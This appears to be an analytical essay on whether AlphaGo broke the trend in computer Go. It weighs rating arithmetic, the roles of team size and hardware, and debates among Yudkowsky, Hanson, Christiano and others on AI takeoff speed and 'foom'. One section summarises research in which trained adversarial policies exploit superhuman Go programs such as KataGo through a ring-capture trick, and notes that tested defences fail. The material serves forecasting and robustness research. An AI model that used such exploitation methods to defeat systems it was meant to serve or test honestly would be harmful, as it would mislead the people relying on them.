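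The answer depends on which rate of progress is used. The best programs were about 6 kyu just before Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006, and they rose 11 grades to 6 dan in eight years, or 1.4 grades a year. A trend that starts in 2012 captures only the slowdown, when Crazy Stone took 26 months to rise from 5 dan to 6 dan, which is less than half a dan a year. The table also includes the long-run average from Thompson and colleagues, and the version of AlphaGo that played Lee, which DeepMind later rated at 3,739.

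| Past rate | Single machine, October 2015 | Distributed, October 2015 | Version that played Lee, March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 grades a year (2006–2014) | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 1 dan a year (Grace) | 2.6 years | 3.7 years | 5.9 years |
| 0.46 dan a year (2012–2014) | 7.5 years | 9.8 years | 15.1 years |
| 84 Elo points a year (Thompson and colleagues) | 9.9 years | 12.8 years | 19.5 years |

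The decimals show the arithmetic, but a result of 9.8 or 9.9 years is effectively equal to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

The two slower rates are harder to defend than the others. The rate for 2012 to 2014 is based on one program gaining one grade. AI Impacts would probably start the trend in an earlier year and account for the slow period when subtracting elapsed time. The average of 84 Elo points a year combines beginner and expert play. A stone is worth fewer Elo points between weak players than between strong ones, so a steady gain of one stone a year is a small Elo gain in the early decades and a much larger one near the top. Dividing a jump at the top by an average taken mostly from lower levels therefore overstates how many years of progress the jump represented.

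The last column measures DeepMind's entire gain over Crazy Stone by March 2016, but AI Impacts compares each data point with the one before it, which would be the October version of AlphaGo. The March version was 595 rating points stronger than that, equal to 2.2 years of progress at one dan a year.

The best guess for October 2015 seems to be a jump of about four years' worth of progress. That is below AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity, but not negligible. AI Impacts illustrates the idea of a discontinuity with a similar jump in 2007, when the ratings of chess programs rose by a bit more than five years' worth of progress. The four-stone jump in the Ing Challenge was equivalent to three years of progress or slightly more.

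### The same estimate in stones

Handicap games against professionals make AlphaGo look less sudden. Zen needed a four-stone handicap to beat Takemiya in March 2012, and AlphaGo beat Lee without one in March 2016. That is one stone a year, the same as the earlier rate, so by this measure there was no discontinuity. AlphaGo's margin over Lee, about 240 Elo points, might be worth another stone, which would put it one year ahead of the trend. If the comparison starts instead from Crazy Stone's four-stone win over Norimoto Yoda in March 2014, AlphaGo was two years ahead, or three with the extra stone.

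The two scales disagree partly because ratings from games among programs seem to exaggerate AlphaGo's lead. By DeepMind's figures, the version that played Lee was nearly eight dan stronger than Crazy Stone. If Crazy Stone was about four stones weaker than a top professional, AlphaGo should have been almost four stones stronger than one. A player that much stronger would have only about a 3% chance of losing at least one of five games, but Lee won one. This evidence isn't decisive, because Lee may have found a particular weakness in AlphaGo, and Crazy Stone's handicap wins make it look stronger than it was. But handicap results at least compare programs with people, as the forecasts did.

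On 23 March 2016, eight days after the match in Seoul ended, Zen, another Go program, beat the 9 dan professional Koichi Kobayashi with a three-stone handicap. By this measure, Zen had improved by one stone in four years and was still three stones short of an even game. AlphaGo was roughly three years ahead of Zen at the traditional pace of improvement, and much further ahead at Zen's own pace over those four years.

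### Effort, data and hardware

Miles Brundage raised a different objection in an essay written between the announcement of the Fan match and the first game against Lee. He found AlphaGo impressive but argued that it looks less sudden given what DeepMind put into it.

AlphaGo's team had 15 to 20 people, while most earlier programs were the work of one or two programmers or a university group, as Grace's survey had also found. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on a large collection of games from KGS, and two of its leading developers, David Silver and Aja Huang, already knew computer Go well. The largest version DeepMind tested ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program was reported to have used. In Brundage's view, comparing that version with Crazy Stone meant comparing two different states of the art, one for small teams with modest computers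 and one for a large, rich laboratory.

Brundage also pointed out that rival programs had started improving again. Facebook had one or two people working on its program darkforest, which combined neural networks with tree search. Its best version reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three dan higher than a few months earlier. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly with neural networks added, was briefly rated around 7 dan in January 2016. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule in reported performance. It was not obvious whether AlphaGo was ahead of a trend adjusted for effort, data and hardware, because hardly anyone had tried to model one.

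DeepMind's own tests allow a rough check of the hardware part. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, AlphaGo's rating was 2,181, only about one dan above Crazy Stone and, by the formula, half a year behind the trend. This low rating probably reflects a bottleneck more than the quality of the method, so it supports Brundage's argument less than it first appears to. Adding a second graphics processor raised the rating by 557 points, while the next six together added only 152, most likely because one graphics processor couldn't keep up with the 40 parallel search threads.

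With two graphics processors, AlphaGo was 809 points above Crazy Stone, a discontinuity of 1.9 years at a rate of progress of one dan a year. By the relation that Thompson and colleagues found, producing that lead through hardware alone would have required hardware about 2,000 times as powerful, far more powerful than two graphics processors. The neural networks must therefore account for most of the lead, though this comparison leaves out the large amount of computation used to train them. The full cluster had 22 times as many graphics processors as the eight-processor machine and was 250 points stronger, somewhat less than the 330-point gain that the same relation predicts.

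Hardware during play explains part of the jump, perhaps one year of the 3.7, and better methods explain more. The effect of team size is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what 15 people would have achieved with Crazy Stone in 2012. The progress of darkforest suggests that even a very small team could gain several dan quickly once it had neural networks, so effort is probably not the whole explanation. It also suggests that somebody else would have reached the level of the top professionals before long if DeepMind had never tried.

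One reply to Brundage is that a sudden rise in effort is itself a break in the trend. In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant, who had the impression that AlphaGo was a discontinuity, guessed that DeepMind had spent far more on Go than any competitor. If so, the jump in playing strength would have followed from a jump in effort. AI Impacts' basic formula is consistent with this reply. It uses only the metric's values and dates, so a jump that came from higher spending counts as much as one that came from a new idea.

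The reply seems right on the simple question of whether the best Go program improved faster than before. Someone extrapolating in 2014 had only the results of small teams to go on, and their forecast would still have been wrong even though a large team's involvement explained the error. Brundage answered that forecasters should have allowed for the possibility that a company with more people, data and computers would take up Go, and that a forecast that ignored it applied only to hobbyists and university groups.

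His adjustments matter more for conclusions about other fields. The same LessWrong participant thought a funding gap as wide as the one in Go was less likely where a system would be economically useful, because more groups would already be spending money on it. Another participant replied that such a gap might still occur in general AI if it was much nearer than most people believed and only a few groups were seriously trying to build it, but found this scenario implausible.

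The size of the jump looks partly like an accident of timing. Brundage himself noted that hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, and that the computers of 10 or 20 years earlier would probably have been too slow for the same algorithms to reach superhuman play. He also noted that a team first trying them 10 or 20 years after AlphaGo might have gone from amateur level to well beyond the best humans in a single step.

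## Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo, and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky was more interested in what AlphaGo implied about AI in general than in Go itself. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had argued that an AI system's abilities could at some point rise extremely fast, which both call "foom", and that this could happen inside a single project ("local" foom). Hanson expected a more gradual rise, spread over many firms. From 2016 to 2021, Yudkowsky used AlphaGo as evidence in several posts and debates, and later events are relevant to much of what he said.

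### A sign that time might be short

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that people sometimes asked him for signs that little time was left before very powerful AI. He said AlphaGo was such a sign, unlike Deep Blue's win at chess or self-driving cars.

Yudkowsky argued, roughly, that chess-style search works badly for Go, and that human masters learn the game intuitively because the human cortex's learning procedure works on problems it did not evolve for. In his view, neural networks had now matched that intuitive skill. DeepMind had also used a single network design to learn many old Atari video games. He concluded that human intelligence was probably less complicated than it looked, and that current algorithms were "touching on keystone, foundational aspects of it".

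Yudkowsky also wrote in the post that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, and he credited DeepMind's paper with this observation. He misread the paper, which described what people had believed. Measured against the trend itself, the October 2015 program was about four years ahead. The mistake matters because Yudkowsky had privately named "sharply above-trend" Go play by a neural algorithm as a warning sign. AlphaGo was clearly a neural algorithm, but its play was less far above the trend than he thought.

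A LessWrong commenter objected that the argument "proves too much". When programs mastered checkers and chess, people had thought that searching through large numbers of combinations was the foundation of intelligence, and Go players use the same cortex as chess players. Someone could have raised the same alarm when Monte Carlo programs reached amateur dan level, since professionals use the same cortex as amateurs.

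This objection is weaker when it relies on chess than when it relies on Monte Carlo tree search. Yudkowsky's point was about the method, and he later said that Deep Blue mostly showed that chess was easier than people had thought, whereas AlphaGo looked like fairly general techniques applied to a special case. But Monte Carlo tree search is also a fairly general technique, and although it raised programs from the level of a middling club player to that of a strong amateur, it turned out not to be a step toward general intelligence by itself.

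The same commenter noted that board games such as Go, where the whole position is visible and nothing is left to chance, are a small and unusual part of what people do. People can also learn from a single example or in surroundings that keep changing, but no neural network of 2016 could do either well. Another participant answered that the brain runs vision and most other thinking on the same circuitry, so networks that had mastered vision and then Go might soon master the rest. The reply was that a laptop also runs spreadsheets and video games on the same circuitry.

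Yudkowsky later granted that nobody knows whether a computer Go champion reliably arrives ten years, or any other period, before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human abilities. His post gave no date, so nobody can judge it right or wrong on timing.

It did name a possible next sign, a similar discontinuous jump in programming ability that would fall short of human level but include things people had thought impossibly difficult for AI. AI programming ability has since gone well past that description. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that, on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, public models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. On its largely software tasks, METR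 found that the length of task models can manage was doubling about every 3.6 months. By AI Impacts' formula, growth that keeps doubling at the same rate, however fast, contains no discontinuity.

There may have been a jump earlier, in 2021, when OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes code. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online chat, Yudkowsky said that Codex had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects smoother progress, replied that such models improve continuously as developers enlarge them, and that the first version was almost useless. The predicted ability did arrive, but it's doubtful that it came in a jump.

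### Whether people can spot a stronger player's mistakes

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) drew more detailed lessons from the match with Lee Sedol. He wrote it after the second game and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third.

Yudkowsky suspected that Lee had been losing slowly from early on, even though professionals thought the positions were even or good for Lee until later in the games. AlphaGo maximises its estimated chance of winning and ignores the margin of victory, so it will give up visible territory to make a half-point win more certain. An observer who thinks move X is best but sees AlphaGo play Y should therefore conclude that they have misjudged one of the two moves.

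Yudkowsky called this property instrumental efficiency. A program is efficient relative to human experts if they can't predict any systematic way in which its moves fall short of winning. Its play can still be imperfect, just as stock prices can be far off even though an ordinary investor can't tell in advance whether a price is too high or too low.

Then Lee won the fourth game, in which several of AlphaGo's moves were as bad as they looked. Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated the essay. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", with most of its strange moves too clever for people to follow and a few simply stupid. He used the term "Kasparov Window" for the period when a program is partly superhuman but a person can still learn to exploit its flaws, and suggested that this period might be longer than he had assumed. He kept the original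 claim for chess, where programs had passed that stage years before.

One critic thought that talk of "bugs" avoided the plain conclusion that AlphaGo was only somewhat better than Lee. Five games are too few to show whether it was somewhat better or much better but with bugs. Later work on other programs supports the idea that a program can be superhuman and still make crude blunders.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. The attack used an adversary trained on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict replies, but it learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

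The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search. The researchers blocked the tactic with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

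The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, so its results don't measure general strength. But human experts learned the ring attack and used it without a computer's help to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training data in December 2022. That stopped the original adversary, but *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that a newly trained adversary could still beat the December 2023 version. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a different attack on the same version, in which KataGo inexplicably gives away two stones.

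| KataGo version | Attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, passing trick blocked | ring | none | 100% |
| 2022, passing trick blocked | ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | ring | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023 | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | new ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |

More search helps KataGo, but it still lost most games to the 2022 adversary with 10 million simulations, far more than it needs to surpass the best humans. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, presented at a 2025 conference, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood adversaries trained specifically against the defended program.

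These results count against the claim that Go programs are instrumentally efficient, since a person can now predict a systematic error in a program that would beat any professional in a normal game. They better support a weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim, that experts may rarely spot such flaws unaided. People had been playing KataGo for years before a program trained against it found the ring attack. However, Lee did find a flaw in AlphaGo during a match.

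### One project, a sudden rise, and a week in January

Yudkowsky also argued in the essay that AlphaGo fitted his "local" model of progress well, because one company with one big insight had jumped far ahead of everyone else. DeepMind had not bought components from companies that sold Go programs, and as far as he knew it had used few of the refinements that made the best open-source programs strong. The one exception he noted was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind took from existing work in the field.

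That is a large exception, since Monte Carlo search had produced most of the previous decade's progress. Rival programs such as darkforest also combined it with neural networks by January 2016, so other teams knew the main ideas, although DeepMind was well ahead in playing strength.

Hanson replied on different grounds, agreeing that a single innovation can make a big difference to one product and that an AI Go program is much like a product in its range of abilities. But he argued that AGI would be more like a nation, because it would have to be competent at nearly every mental task that matters to an economy. Nations grow steadily by adding up innovations from a great many teams, and one innovation rarely matters much to the total. Hanson asked anyone who thought AI was different to compile a dataset of software projects and show that some class of them combined large jumps with broad scope.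 AlphaGo alone doesn't show this, because its range was so narrow.

Yudkowsky also argued that progress can jump without warning. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Yudkowsky joked on Twitter that it had taken only five months to get from one person on Mars to an overpopulated planet. He meant the five months between the Fan and Lee matches, when AlphaGo gained 595 points by DeepMind's ratings. He expected bigger jumps as AI improved, because researchers would apply each new insight on more powerful hardware. The example shows that a company can improve a promising prototype very quickly once it commits people and computers to it, but not that such jumps become more common.

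Yudkowsky's last claim was that AI passes quickly through the level of the best humans. He wrote that there had been a time when programs were about as good as the top players, "and it was a week in late January". Early in the first game, he had tweeted that a close match would surprise him most, since DeepMind had fixed the date in advance and was unlikely to have made exactly enough progress for the two sides to be equal. The 4–1 result fits this, but two equal players would also produce a score that lopsided quite often.

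DeepMind's ratings allow a rough check on the week in January. If AlphaGo was 240 points stronger than Lee in March and had improved by a constant 119 points a month since October, it would have drawn level with him in early January. It would have spent about seven weeks within 100 points of him, close enough for the weaker player to win at least 36% of games. That is still a very short time, though the true period was probably longer, because games between versions of one program exaggerate gains against people. The claim also holds only if human level is defined narrowly, since programs had needed more than three years to get from Zen's 5 dan to the win over Fan, and decades to get that far from beginner level.

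### The 2017 exchange over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a stronger case, and in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted it as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge and specialised components would stop any one AI project from racing ahead. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games or the centuries of Go knowledge behind them, and it played better than its predecessors. It also had a simpler design, with one network in place of two.

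Yudkowsky also stressed the speed. In two years, Go programs had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to so far above human level that DeepMind lost interest. Most of his argument for foom had been about AI that improves its own design. AlphaGo Zero did not do that, so something resembling foom seemed possible even without such self-improvement. He wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, and had lost money betting against it, because reality was more extreme than his own position.

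Hanson answered that computer science already had plenty of simple, general tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Architecture can matter a lot for a single tool, but software with a broad range of uses combines many tools in complicated ways, and most of the work goes into managing the complications. He thought the best evidence about whether AGI needs that complexity would come from the broadest systems available, and that the simplicity of one Go program provided little evidence.

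In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had to be at least weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero to a big terrorist attack, which is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent. Every day without an attack is slight evidence of the opposite, and over the whole period the two may cancel out. This reasoning works in general but is less convincing here, because AlphaGo Zero was also simpler than the program it replaced. The reader's point was that the new tool had made other parts unnecessary, not just added to the tools already available.

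A participant who leaned toward Hanson said they would change their mind if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. By that test, the evidence since 2017 has shifted toward Yudkowsky's side. Language models of one basic design have taken on an increasing range of tasks, largely because developers made them bigger. This supports him on simplicity, but it doesn't show whether one project can get far ahead of the rest of the world.

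### The dialogues with Christiano

Christiano accepts that AI could eventually transform the world very quickly. But he expects earlier systems to do nearly the same things somewhat less well, so the rapid transformation would follow years of visible and growing effects. In their September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over whether AlphaGo was a counterexample to this view.

Yudkowsky held that small changes in technology can produce large changes in results. He said AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". It had technical precursors, he argued, but they would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. This is slightly at odds with his 2016 essay, which attributed AlphaGo to a big insight. The two statements are compatible if the insight lay in combining known parts, but in that case other teams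 already had most of what they needed.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the break in the trend. He argued that someone can "pull an AlphaGo" when a field's best systems have been built by individual programmers and a large lab takes over, because it is easy to improve something when little money has been spent on it. He expected companies to have invested so much by the time AGI is close that no such easy gains would remain. He also estimated that even the jump in Go amounted to only a few years of progress.

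A week later, his estimate of the jump grew during a chat joined by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, transcribed in *Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky*. He first judged that beating the best human was no great discontinuity, since programs had been gaining about a stone a year since 1980. He then looked at AlphaGo Zero (which he called AlphaZero), which was rated about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He reduced this to between seven and nine years to allow for hardware and inflated ratings, but his final guess was about ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

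The concession is real, although it concerns AlphaGo Zero, a later program than the ones that beat Fan and Lee. DeepMind built several versions between the 2012 baseline and AlphaGo Zero, and a method that compares each version with the one before would divide the ten years of progress among them. But an outside observer would have seen the best program move ten years ahead of schedule by late 2017.

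Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure of progress. He asked what the history of chess would look like in pawn handicaps, and suspected that someone had searched for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable afterwards. Christiano and colleagues cleared up part of this by explaining that Christiano was using "stone" for a fixed number of Elo points and that the graph of past progress was older than AlphaGo. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the wider debate, reports Yudkowsky's more general argument that progress may look gradual only in retrospect, once people know what to plot. For Go this is only half true, because the right measure existed in 2013 but hardly anyone used it to make a forecast.

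Christiano's explanation that computer Go had attracted little investment fits the facts well, since DeepMind's team was far larger than those behind most earlier programs. It doesn't settle whether AGI will come from a crowded field. In a later comment on the 2017 essay, a LessWrong reader suggested that companies might compete over a shallow kind of AI that sells well, while the ideas needed for a deeper kind fall outside that work and attract little money until someone tries them. A jump like AlphaGo's could then happen even in a well-funded industry. Christiano found this unlikely because he thought the same technology would serve both purposes.

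He also complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had proved him right without having predicted anything that others had not. The complaint is fair in the case of Go, since Yudkowsky had bet the other way. When Christiano proposed measuring Go progress against research spending, Yudkowsky said he had no strong expectation about the result. Christiano granted that AI research done by AI would speed up extremely fast if it turned out to resemble AlphaZero.

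### The dispute over "The Problem"

The speed of progress in Go came up again in 2025, when LessWrong readers discussed *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of its case that superhuman AI endangers humanity. They debated the statement that Go programs had "instantly" gone from being too weak to train against to being far better training opponents than any human.

One commenter who knew the Go world called this untrue. Zen was already 5 dan in 2011, stronger than the vast majority of hobbyists, and the commenter knew people who trained against it. The commenter thought that by 2014 programs were useful even to players preparing for professional certification. The last stretch still took from October 2015 to March 2016, and even then Lee won a game. The commenter doubted that programs are vastly better training partners than people even now, because professionals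 still regularly practise with one another. They added, much as Christiano had, that if there had been money to be made from strong Go programs, progress would have started earlier and taken longer.

Another participant asked about an older summary in Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*, which said programs had gone from never having won a professional game to "overwhelming world champion" in six months. The commenter accepted this as accurate but said it made progress look more sudden by leaving out 2011 to 2015, when programs were about as good as the strongest amateurs. Calling the summary accurate was generous, since Fuego had beaten a professional on the small board years earlier, and in March 2016 AlphaGo had not yet played the top-ranked Ke Jie.
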